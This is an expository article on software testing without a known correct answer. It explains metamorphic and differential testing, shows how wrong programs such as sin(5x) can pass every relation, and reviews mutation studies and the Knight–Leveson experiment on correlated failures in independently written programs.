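# Consistent but wrong: errors that metamorphic and differential testing cannot detect

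## How can a system be tested without knowing the right answers?

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and checking whether the outputs are right, but for many systems nobody has a practical way to check. Testers commonly get around this by checking for consistency instead. In *metamorphic testing*, they run one system on several related inputs and check that the outputs fit together. In *differential testing*, they run several systems on the same input and look for disagreement. Neither method requires knowing the right answers, and testers have used them to find real faults in compilers, search engines and, more recently, AI models. However, because both methods detect only inconsistency, they can miss a wrong answer that is consistent with the system's other answers or with those of other systems.

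### The oracle problem

A *test oracle* is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The simplest oracle is a list of inputs with their expected outputs. For an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, the list would be photos that people have labelled as dogs, cats and so on. Barr and colleagues also define an ideal oracle, the *ground truth*, which is always right but which testers can consult only in trivial cases. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person must judge the output.

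The *oracle problem* is the lack of a practical way to check a program's answers. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that some programs exist because nobody knows the answer. Other answers can be checked in principle but not in practice. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. To confirm that a path is the shortest, a tester might have to list every alternative, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of points.

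*Using Metamorphic Relations to Verify and Enhance Artcode Classification* (2021) names image classification as another area with an oracle problem. Almost anyone can recognise a dog in one photo, but nobody will label every photo that a classifier processes in use. Labelling is harder still for language models. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) observes that small changes of wording can change a model's behaviour, so confidence in it may require millions of test inputs. He also notes that many questions have several acceptable answers, so even human markers may disagree. Companies that build a product on a ready-made model need no labelled data to train it, so they usually have none to test it with.

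### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing dates from a technical report at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, *Metamorphic Testing*. In it, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers studied the tests that exposed errors but made no further use of the ones that passed. They proposed assuming that errors remained in the program even so, and building new tests from the ones that had passed.

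One of its examples is a faulty shortest-path program. Asked for the route from point *c* to point *a* in a small network, the program returns a path through *b* with a length of 34. In a large network nobody could easily tell whether a shorter path exists. But the distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*, and the distances from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a* must add up to the total. Running the program on these extra queries exposes the fault without the tester needing to know the true distance. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) records that programmers had checked numerical software against mathematical identities before 1998. Chen and colleagues generalised the approach from identities to relations of any kind.

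For an image classifier, a metamorphic test runs as follows:

1. Take a photo, with or without a label. This is the *source input*.
2. Apply a transformation that should not affect the answer, such as rotating the photo by ten degrees. The rotated photo is the *follow-up input*.
3. Run the classifier on both photos.
4. Check the *output relation*, which here requires the two labels to be the same. If they differ, report a violation.

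The rule that links the inputs to the outputs is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and a system *f*, it has the form

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

Whenever the input relation *R*ᵢ holds (the second photo is a rotated copy of the first), the output relation *R*ₒ must hold (the labels match). The output relation can be looser than equality. In an example from Segura and colleagues, a search engine should not return more results when the user adds a keyword to the query. In mathematical software the relations are often exact, such as sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*).

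The method is attractive because one relation can be used to test any number of photos that a machine can collect and rotate, without a separate label for each. Terragni lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used it, and *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard for software testing now includes it.

### Differential testing

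The founding paper of differential testing, McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), described a system that the computer maker DIGITAL had used to test compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The system generated random test programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared the results. If some of the compilers crashed or the outputs differed, the system generally kept the case as a possible bug for a person to examine. It discarded cases in which every run finished and all the outputs agreed.

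Barr and colleagues credit Davis and Weyuker with the idea of checking a program against a second, independent version, which Davis and Weyuker called a *pseudo-oracle*. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) later applied the idea to neural networks, comparing networks that did the same job, such as steering cars. If one network steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

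To test the image classifier, the tester gives the same photo to classifier A and classifier B and compares the labels. If A outputs "cat" and B outputs "dog", at least one of them is wrong. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists as a main difficulty that the comparison does not show which system is at fault. To find out, a person has to look at the photo, or the tester has to add more classifiers and trust the majority.

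In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues reject the view that differential testing is a special case of metamorphic testing with "all versions agree" as the relation. A metamorphic relation connects different inputs, while differential testing holds the input fixed and varies the system. Because the two methods vary different things, they miss different errors.

### A dog that passes as a cat

Suppose the photo shows a dog and classifier A labels it "cat". The tester has no correct label for the photo, so does not know that A is wrong. The tester rotates the photo, and A again outputs "cat". The labels match, so the metamorphic test passes. The tester then gives the original photo to classifier B, which also outputs "cat", so the differential test passes too and the error goes undetected.

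A's mistake is a *consistent error*, a wrong output that violates none of the relations the tester checks. It is also a *shared error*, a mistake that two or more systems make on the same input. Either kind can occur without the other. The table shows the possibilities for a photo of a dog that A mislabels as a cat.

| A, original photo | A, rotated photo | B, original photo | Metamorphic test of A | Differential test of A and B | A's error is |
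|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | dog | fails | fails | neither consistent nor shared |
| cat | cat | dog | passes | fails | consistent |
| cat | dog | cat | fails | passes | shared |
| cat | cat | cat | passes | passes | consistent and shared |

An error is consistent only if the transformation leaves its cause in place. If A relies on the sofa in the background because most of its training photos of cats had one, rotating the photo doesn't remove the sofa. The tester might catch this error with a new relation that replaces the background. A and B can share an error if the same cause affects both, such as a batch of mislabelled photos in the training data of each. A third classifier with different training data would be more likely than a new relation to reveal that error.

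Both terms therefore depend on what the tester has chosen to check. An error that is consistent under one set of relations may become inconsistent when more relations are added. In a milder form of shared error, two systems are wrong on the same input but give different outputs. If A labels the dog "cat" and B labels it "fox", comparing them still raises an alarm. Comparison misses the error only when the systems give the same wrong output.

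Pei and colleagues recognised in 2017 that their tool produces no test case if all the networks under test make the same mistake, but they judged this unlikely. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reported that it does happen. Some unusual inputs passed as correct in a comparison of several networks because all of them predicted similar labels. The paper also gave a reason to expect more such cases, since one group of experts may build all the versions and make the same errors in each.

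### Why a violation proves more than a pass

This weakness comes from the logic of the tests, though better engineering can reduce it. A metamorphic relation is a *necessary condition* for correctness, but not a *sufficient* one. If A labels every image correctly, it must give the same label to a picture of a dog and a rotated copy of it. If the labels differ, A has made at least one mistake, but if they match, both could still be wrong.

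The same holds for comparison. If the photo has only one correct label and A and B are both correct, they agree, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong. But they would also agree if both were wrong in the same way, so the tester can't conclude from agreement that they are right.

A program that passes may still violate the relation on a photo that nobody tried. Chen and colleagues describe methods that aim to rule this out by proving that a program satisfies a relation on all inputs. Such a proof would still not show that the program's answers are correct. A classifier that labelled every image "cat" would satisfy the rotation relation on every photo. Adding relations can expose more of these errors, but the 2018 review warns that even a complete set, if anyone could assemble one, might not be equivalent to an oracle.

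Barr and colleagues call an oracle *complete* if it accepts every correct behaviour, and *sound* if every behaviour it accepts is correct. By these definitions, a metamorphic test with a valid relation is complete but not sound. The 1998 report that introduced the method made the same point about *program checkers*, which the computer scientist Manuel Blum had devised earlier to verify a program's output. If a checker rejects the output, the output is wrong, but acceptance does not guarantee that it is right.

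A violation shows that something is wrong, but not which output is incorrect. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019), which tested an image classifier, distinguishes the *violation rate*, how often the prediction changes after a transformation, from the rate of actual failures. The two rates can differ because the classifier may mislabel the original image and then label the transformed one correctly.

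Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations and four tasks, including question answering and sentiment analysis. Their source inputs came from datasets with human labels, so they could compare each test's verdict with whether the source output was correct. In about 10% of the tests, the source output was wrong and the relation was violated. In about another 27%, the source output was wrong but the relation held, so nearly three in four tests that started from a wrong answer passed.

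That figure is uncertain because one of the tasks, naming the relation between two entities in a text, allows several correct answers, and the labels probably marked some of them as wrong. But the same pattern appears in question answering, where 21% of the tests passed on a wrong answer and only 3% failed on one. GPT-4 gave the fewest wrong answers of the three models, yet about four in five of the tests that began with one of its wrong answers passed, a slightly higher share than for the other two. All three models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are better treated as evidence that consistent errors can outnumber the errors these tests detect than as an estimate for today's systems.

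### False alarms

These tests assume that the relation is valid. If it is not, a correct system can fail. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits should change its label when a 6 is turned upside down, because the result is a 9. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a small calculator program with a relation that required the sum of two numbers to increase when both were multiplied by a constant greater than 1. The relation held in 99% of the tests of addition and failed only when both numbers were 0, because the correct sum was still 0 after the multiplication.

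Differential testing can also leave it unclear whether a result is wrong. McKeeman noted that two C compilers can give different results and both be correct, because the language standard leaves some choices open.

False alarms take time to check, but a person can at least see and dismiss them, whereas a consistent error raises no alarm. False alarms are common with natural language because a transformation can easily change the meaning of a text. One of the relations that Cho and colleagues used introduces a misspelling that should leave the answer unchanged, but in one test it turned the "capital" of Chile into the "apitpul" of Chile. The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. Most of the remaining alarms came from faulty transformations or from the software that compared the outputs.

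## Which wrong programs satisfy every relation, and how many faults slip through?

A program can satisfy a relation on every input and still be wrong, like the classifier that labels every image "cat". For simple mathematical functions, researchers can work out which wrong versions pass. Nobody can do this for larger programs, so researchers plant faults in them and count how many the relations miss.

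### Five relations that do not pin down the sine

Suppose a tester has to check a program that should compute sin(*x*), with *x* in radians, and has no table of sines. Textbook identities supply five relations:

- *reflection*: *f*(π − *x*) = *f*(*x*)
- *oddness*: *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*)
- *periodicity*: *f*(*x* + 2π) = *f*(*x*)
- *triple angle*: *f*(3*x*) = 3*f*(*x*) − 4*f*(*x*)³
- *sum of squares*: *f*(*x*)² + *f*(π/2 − *x*)² = 1

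Together they rule out many wrong programs. A program that always outputs 0 violates the sum of squares, one that computes the cosine violates oddness, and one that computes 2 sin(*x*) violates the triple-angle relation. But a program that computes sin(5*x*) by mistake satisfies all five:

- Reflection holds because sin(5π − 5*x*) = sin(5*x*).
- Oddness holds because sin(−5*x*) = −sin(5*x*).
- Periodicity holds because adding 2π to *x* adds 10π to 5*x*, which is five full turns.
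- The triple-angle identity is true of every angle, including 5*x*, so sin(15*x*) = 3 sin(5*x*) − 4 sin³(5*x*).
- The sum of squares holds because sin(5π/2 − 5*x*) = cos(5*x*), and the squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1.

The same steps work for sin(3*x*). The only difference is that sin(3π/2 − 3*x*) equals −cos(3*x*), and squaring removes the minus sign. They also work for sin(*kx*) whenever *k* is an odd integer, so infinitely many wrong programs pass. The program with *k* = −1 gets the sign of every non-zero answer wrong.

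A set of relations defines the set of functions that satisfy all of them on every input. Testing with those relations can reject a program that computes a function outside this set, but it cannot distinguish between functions in the set. If a program computes a wrong function that is in the set, all its wrong outputs are consistent errors.

The number of relations is a poor guide to the size of the set of wrong programs that pass. Periodicity, for example, rules out no additional programs, because reflection and oddness already imply it. Together they give *f*(*x* + π) = *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*), and applying this twice gives *f*(*x* + 2π) = *f*(*x*). The sum of squares matters much more, because without it the program that always outputs 0 would pass.

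### What a few known values add

The tester can narrow the set with a correct answer from another source, such as sin(π/6) = 1/2. This excludes sin(3*x*), which gives 1 at that point, but not sin(5*x*), which also gives 1/2. A second value, sin(π/4) ≈ 0.707, excludes sin(5*x*).

| Program computes | Output at π/6 (correct: 0.5) | Output at π/4 (correct: 0.707) | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(*x*) | 0.5 | 0.707 | yes |
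| sin(3*x*) | 1 | 0.707 | no |
| sin(5*x*) | 0.5 | −0.707 | no |
| sin(17*x*) | 0.5 | 0.707 | yes |

Two values are still not enough, since sin(17*x*) satisfies all five relations and matches both. An input that is not a simple fraction of π, such as *x* = 1, works better. There, sin(*x*) is the only function of the form sin(*kx*) with odd *k* that gives exactly the right answer. But if the tester knows the answer only to four decimal places, sin(711*x*) also matches.

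A program can also satisfy all five relations while using different formulas for different inputs. A function could equal sin(*x*) at every rational multiple of π and sin(5*x*) everywhere else. The relations would hold because each links rational multiples of π only to one another. This function would also agree with every sine in a table of standard angles.

Wrong programs can satisfy other relations too. The cosine satisfies the strong condition *f*(*y* + *x*) + *f*(*y* − *x*) = 2*f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) for every pair of inputs, but so do other functions. *D'Alembert Equation* (Polyanin, 2004) lists the solutions as cos(*Cx*), the hyperbolic cosine cosh(*Cx*) and the constant 0, where *C* can be any number.

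How much information a tester needs beyond the relation depends on the function. In *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014) study programs that multiply a whole number by a constant *b*. The relation *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) holds for multiplication by any constant, so a program that multiplies by 7 instead of 6 satisfies it. Also checking one known value, such as *f*(1) = 6, rules out every constant except 6.

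Devadas and Rubinfeld's test uses *b* times a power of two, which in binary only requires shifting the digits of *b*. About 1,300 random checks give at least a three-quarters chance of rejecting any program that is wrong on an eighth or more of its inputs, however many possible inputs there are. When the tester doesn't know *b*, they offer only a weaker test, which takes *b* from the program's own output and accepts multiplication by any constant.

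Occasionally the relations alone rule out every wrong program. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes two checks for a program that computes the remainder when *x* is divided by *R*. The linearity check requires the remainder of a sum to equal the sum of the remainders, modulo *R*. A program that always outputs 0 passes it. The neighbour check requires the output to go up by 1 when the input does, wrapping round to 0 at *R*. A program whose answers are all too high by 2 passes this check, but only a correct program passes both on every input. The neighbour check helps because it fixes how much the output changes when the input goes up by 1, which the linearity check does not.

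### Counting missed faults with mutants

Few programs are simple enough for this kind of algebra, so testers usually use *mutation analysis* instead. A tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with a small deliberate change such as a plus sign in place of a minus. A test *kills* a mutant if it detects the fault, and otherwise the mutant *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

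*Code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests run, is an easier measure but a poor one for this purpose. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) points out that two relations can run the same code even if one detects many more faults.

*GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that searches for relations automatically. One of its test subjects is a method that computes powers by repeated squaring. A mutant of this method leaves out the squaring step, so it returns 2 for 2⁸ instead of 256. Under one relation the tool found, lowering the exponent by one must divide the result by the base. The mutant returns 8 for 2⁷, but the relation requires 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so this test kills the mutant.

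Starting from 2³, however, the test passes even though both outputs are wrong. The mutant returns 4 for 2³ and 2 for 2², instead of 8 and 4, and the relation holds because 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The same happens for every odd exponent from 3 upwards. A tester who tried only those exponents would never detect the fault, even though the relation can expose it. Ayerdi and colleagues call a case a *false negative* of the relation when at least one of the two outputs is wrong but the relation holds.

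A mutant can also survive for reasons that have nothing to do with the relations. The tests may never have triggered the fault, in which case every output was correct. Or the mutant may be *equivalent* to the original, meaning that the change makes no difference on any input. Equivalent mutants are common. In *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) found 67 among the 187 mutants of a program that calculates baggage fees. No algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants, so the researchers checked the mutants that had given the same outputs as the original by hand. To measure how many faults the relations themselves miss, researchers also need to count how many an oracle would detect.

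### Students' relations for five programs

Liu, Kuo and colleagues made that comparison in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014). They recruited students who had never used metamorphic testing and gave them three hours of training. The students then worked alone and had ninety minutes per program to write as many relations as they could. The five Java programs were 153 to 929 lines long and did tasks such as multiplying matrices and finding the nearest neighbours of a point. The trainers discarded 11 invalid relations, which left 99.

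The researchers generated 4,733 mutants and tested them in three ways, each with about 1,000 inputs. Random testing without an oracle could detect a fault only if the program crashed. Random testing with an oracle also compared each output with that of the original program. Metamorphic testing looked for crashes and violated relations. To place the relations between the two kinds of random testing, Liu and colleagues defined an *oracle imitation measure*:

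oracle imitation = (*M* − *C*) / (*O* − *C*)

Here *M* is the number of mutants that metamorphic testing detects, *O* is the number that random testing detects with an oracle, and *C* is the number that random testing detects from crashes alone. If *M* is 300, *O* is 500 and *C* is 100, the measure is (300 − 100)/(500 − 100), or 0.5. A value of 0 means that metamorphic testing detects no more mutants than random testing does from crashes alone, and a value of 1 means that it detects as many as random testing does with an oracle.

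Scores for single relations varied widely. Of the 99, just over half scored at least 0.5, 19 scored at least 0.9, and 14 scored less than 0.1. Using all the relations for a program together gave much higher scores: 0.96 for nearest neighbours, 1.00 for a set-covering program, 1.02 for a knapsack-packing program, 1.03 for a program that simplifies automata, and 1.18 for matrix multiplication.

A score can exceed 1 because the two methods ran on different inputs. Metamorphic testing creates follow-up inputs, and some of these triggered faults that the random inputs did not. On identical inputs, a score above 1 would be impossible, since a valid relation can be violated only if at least one output is wrong, and an oracle would detect that output too. Because the inputs differed, a score of 1 means that the two methods detected equally many mutants, but not necessarily the same ones.

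Testers did not need every relation to get most of this benefit. On average, three to six relations chosen at random were enough for a score of 0.9. To see whether variety helped, the researchers had four experienced assessors sort the relations into groups of similar ones, then compared relations drawn from different groups with the same number drawn at random. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the varied selections detected more mutants, and more reliably.

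The relations also revealed three real faults in the original programs. One, in the knapsack program, violated only 11 of that program's 27 relations, so a tester using only one of the other 16 would have missed it. After repairing the faults, the researchers treated the programs as correct, partly because they now satisfied every relation. If a program still contained a fault that violated none of the relations, the experiment would have counted its wrong outputs as right. The scores therefore measure how well the relations detect planted faults, but cannot show whether the original programs contained consistent errors.

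### Published relations for a classifier

In *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, Saha and Kanewala (2019) obtained a far worse result. They tested the *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier in Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit. This classifier gives a new item the most common label among the *k* most similar training examples. They used eleven relations from an earlier study by Xie and colleagues. For example, reordering the features should not change any prediction, and renaming the classes should rename the predictions to match.

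The relations killed 105 of 709 mutants, or 14.8%. In the earlier study, they had killed 19 of 24. Saha and Kanewala suspect that the earlier mutants came from a narrow selection of changes and did not represent the faults the program could have.

Their own figure is uncertain too. In a separate experiment, the relations killed 43.6% of 100 mutants from one tool and 35.1% of 100 from another. The full set of 709 had 609 mutants from the first tool and 100 from the second. If the relations killed about 35 of the second group, they killed only about 70 of the first, or 11%. A random sample of 100 from the first group should then contain about 11 killed mutants, not 44. The researchers conclude that the relations do worse as the number of mutants grows, but a larger random sample from the same pool should not lower the expected rate, so the experiments probably differed in some other way.

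### Why the two results differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Saha and Kanewala |
|---|---|---|
| Software | five algorithmic programs | one classifier |
| Relations | 99, written for particular programs | 11, written for classifiers in general |
| Mutants | 4,733 | 709 |
| Test data | about 1,000 inputs per run | random data sets with random labels |
| Comparison | mutants that an oracle detected | mutants whose changed code the tests ran |
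| Result with all relations | 0.96 to 1.18 | 14.8% |

Part of the gap arises because the two studies use different denominators. Liu and colleagues compare the relations with an oracle, whereas Saha and Kanewala have no oracle and count every mutant whose changed statement the tests ran. The 85% of mutants that their relations didn't detect may include some that never produced a wrong label on the test data, which even an oracle would have missed. Saha and Kanewala can't separate these from the mutants that did produce wrong labels, so their result doesn't mean that 85% of a classifier's errors are consistent.

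The type of program probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbours program and scored 0.96. Their program returns the neighbours themselves, while Weka's classifier reduces them to a single label. If a fault replaces one of three neighbours, the first program's output changes, but the majority label may stay the same.

Ten of the eleven relations for the classifier require a prediction to stay the same after some change to the data. A broken classifier that gave every item the same label would satisfy all ten. Only the relation that renames the classes requires the prediction to change, and it killed more mutants than any other. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that similar relations tend to miss the same faults.

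Some serious faults would get past even that relation. A mutant that picks the farthest training examples instead of the nearest would make nearly useless predictions. But like sin(5*x*), it has the same symmetries as the correct function, so its predictions would stay the same if the tester reordered the features or multiplied them all by the same number, and its predicted labels would change to match if the tester renamed the classes.

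The test data could also have contributed. Saha and Kanewala varied the number of examples from 30 to 200 and found almost no effect, but they always generated the data at random. They suggest that data chosen to run more of the code might reveal more faults. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across both sets of programs, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Do mutants resemble real faults?

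Both studies use mutants in place of programmers' mistakes. The justification is the *coupling effect*, the idea that tests that detect simple faults are likely to detect complex ones too. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes this as a founding assumption of mutation testing.

The evidence for ordinary software is fairly good. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses a classification by Just and colleagues of 357 real faults from Java projects. A real fault counts as coupled to a set of mutants if a test that detects all the mutants also detects the fault. Of the 357 faults, 262 (73%) were coupled to mutants, and another 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation. The remaining 63 (18%) were not coupled, so a perfect mutation score would give no assurance about faults like these.

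Standard mutants can miss whole types of fault in specialised software. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote mutants that break scientific properties, such as the conservation of energy or the convergence of a calculation. Only about 5% of them overlapped with the 1,250 mutants a standard tool produced for the same 12 small programs. Three of their five types of fault did not appear among the standard mutants.

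The researchers' relations did poorly on these faults. Relations aimed at the property a mutant broke had an average score of 0.275, and relations aimed at other properties averaged 0.061. The difference was smaller than the large effect the researchers had set in advance as their threshold. Some surviving mutants gave wrong outputs that happened to satisfy the relation, which makes them consistent errors in the strict sense.

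The Weka mutants are faults in the code that does the classifying. But a learned model can be wrong even if every line of its code is right, because it also depends on its training data. If a classifier has learned to recognise cats by the sofa behind them, its code contains no faulty statement that a mutation tool could reproduce.

Researchers have therefore developed mutants for neural networks. DeepMutation++ changes a network after training, for example by altering its weights, the numbers it learns. DeepCrime changes the training data or settings and retrains the network, with changes based on studies of real developers' faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically checked whether either kind of mutant resembled real faults. *TensorMutation* (2026) cites a comparison by its authors in which DeepCrime mutants behaved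 more like real faults, and were more strongly coupled to them, than DeepMutation++ mutants.

This makes DeepCrime the better choice of the two, but although its mutants imitate developers' mistakes more closely, they may still be a poor guide to what a network learns from flawed data. Labelled examples, where they exist, give a more direct measure. Cho and colleagues, for example, used language models' own wrong answers instead of mutants.

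### When is a set of relations adequate?

Testers also need some way to judge whether they have enough relations. Ideally, the relations would cover every property that a correct program must have, but Fu and colleagues argue that nobody can obtain a full list of those properties. They instead propose *k-MR coverage*, which requires only that each part of the program be tested with at least *k* different relations.

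To calculate the adequacy of the tests, the tester chooses what the inputs should cover, such as every statement in the code. For each statement, the tester finds the input that reaches it and is checked against the most relations. With *k* = 3, a statement scores 2/3 if its best input is checked against two relations, 1 if that input is checked against three or more, and 0 if no input reaches the statement. The adequacy is the average score over all statements.

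In experiments with seven programs, test suites with higher adequacy usually killed more mutants. Adequacy is therefore a useful guide to where to add relations, but a perfect score does not rule out consistent errors. Suppose a program's only statement returns sin(5*x*), and the tests check one input against all five sine relations. The five relations impose four different conditions on the outputs, because reflection and periodicity both require two outputs to be equal. The tests would therefore have full adequacy at *k* = 4, the highest value that Fu and colleagues tried, but the program would still be wrong.

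A tool that generates relations has to evaluate them in a similar way. Ayerdi and colleagues use mutants, and their tool favors relations that raise no false alarms and miss few of the mutants. It produced relations they call effective for 18 of 23 Java methods, but they require only a mutation score above 20%, so effective relations can still miss most of the planted faults.

### Choosing a minimum complete set

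Testers may also have more relations than they have time to run, especially if the program is a long scientific simulation. They then want the smallest set that detects as much as the full collection. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*, define the problem with a table of which relations detect which mutants. They call a set of relations *complete* if it detects every mutant that at least one relation in the full collection detects.

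This table gives a small example using the sine relations. Each column is a relation, and each row is a wrong program used in place of a mutant.

| Program computes | Reflection | Oddness | Periodicity | Triple angle | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | detects |
| 2 sin(*x*) | – | – | – | detects | detects |
| sin(2*x*) | detects | – | – | – | detects |
| cos(*x*) | detects | detects | – | detects | – |
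| sin(5*x*) | – | – | – | – | – |

Only the sum of squares detects the program that always outputs 0, so a complete set must include it. It also detects 2 sin(*x*) and sin(2*x*). That leaves cos(*x*), which reflection, oddness or the triple-angle relation would detect. Two relations are therefore enough, such as reflection and the sum of squares.

As the numbers of relations and mutants grow, it becomes hard to find the smallest set of relations that detects all the target mutants. Li and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to *Set Cover* and therefore NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method always finds the smallest set. A simple shortcut is to keep adding the relation that detects the most remaining mutants. The resulting set can be up to 1 + ln *q* times as large as the smallest one, where *q* is the number of mutants to detect. For 700 mutants, that is about 7.6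 times as large. No efficient method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Testers can also take a shortcut by grouping similar mutants and keeping one from each group. Li and colleagues show that this preserves all the requirements only if, for every mutant left out, some kept mutant is detected by the same relations or a subset of them. For example, if the tester keeps the program that always outputs 0, any set of relations that detects it must include the sum of squares and will also detect 2 sin(*x*). If the tester keeps 2 sin(*x*) instead, the triple-angle relation alone seems to be enough, but it misses the program that always outputs 0. When the condition fails, the tester may need many more relations than the groups suggest, with no upper limit on the difference.

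Completeness in this sense depends on the table. The definition leaves out any mutant that no relation detects, so the program that computes sin(5*x*) does not count against the set. Li and colleagues report such mutants separately, as gaps in what the relations can test. A tester who reads only that a set is complete could easily overlook these mutants, although they are the consistent errors that matter most.

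The table also contains only the faults that someone thought to include. A program that returned |sin(*x*)|, making negative answers positive, would satisfy both reflection and the sum of squares. It would violate oddness, but the tester discarded that relation because the other two covered every detectable fault on the list.

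## Why do independently written programs fail on the same inputs?

Differential testing doesn't require the tester to choose metamorphic relations, but how well it works depends on how often separately written programs make the same mistakes. Engineers have studied this since the late 1970s, when they began to consider running several programs side by side in aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors.

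### N-version programming

In *N-version programming*, N separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side on every input, and a voter returns the majority output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) credits the idea to Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, who adapted it from hardware that runs several copies of a component in case one breaks.

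Voting is attractive because it makes failures much rarer if the programs fail independently. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000. The vote fails only if at least two of them fail together. If their failures are independent, any given pair fails together on 1 input in a million. There are three pairs, so the vote fails on about 3 inputs in a million.

Testing alone rarely supports a claim of very high reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 failure-free runs to be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and ten times as many runs for a limit of once in 10,000. If failures were independent, engineers could test each program to a modest standard and multiply their failure probabilities to estimate how often they would all fail together.

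If programs failed independently, differential testing would also be almost as good as an oracle. Some engineers proposed writing two versions of a safety-critical program, running both on a huge number of inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. Two early experiments had used this method, so they could not have detected an error that both versions made.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

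Knight and Leveson published the first large test of the assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision.

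Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from the reference program's.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. (Ron and colleagues put the number of programs with failures at 24, but the original table shows 21.) To find how many joint failures to expect, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate *p*ᵢ and calculated the chance that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent:

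*P*(two or more fail) = 1 − *P*(none fail) − *P*(exactly one fails)

Here *P*(none fail) is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). The formula predicts about 126 such inputs in a million, but the experiment produced 1,255. That count is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction (the test statistic was 100.51), and a value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

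| Programs failing together | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs also failed on all 71. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures between the Virginia program and either Irvine program would have been less than 0.1.

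Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs rounded their numbers, so borderline cases came out differently. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a line. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those.

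Comparing two programs cannot reveal an error when both get the same true-or-false value wrong, but it would have caught any of the 1,255 joint failures in which they got different values wrong. However, the reference program was in effect a twenty-eighth version, so if all 28 programs shared a fault, the experiment would have counted the resulting errors as correct. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely and noted that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion.

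### Objections to the experiment

Avizienis and his former students argued that the programmers had followed no disciplined process, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that stricter development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than the critics' own, wherever the critics had published failure rates. A NASA-led team had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, after testing 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

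The reply is convincing on independence, but neither study used professional programmers or large systems. Knight and Leveson limited their original conclusion to the one program they studied, but they noted that their most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

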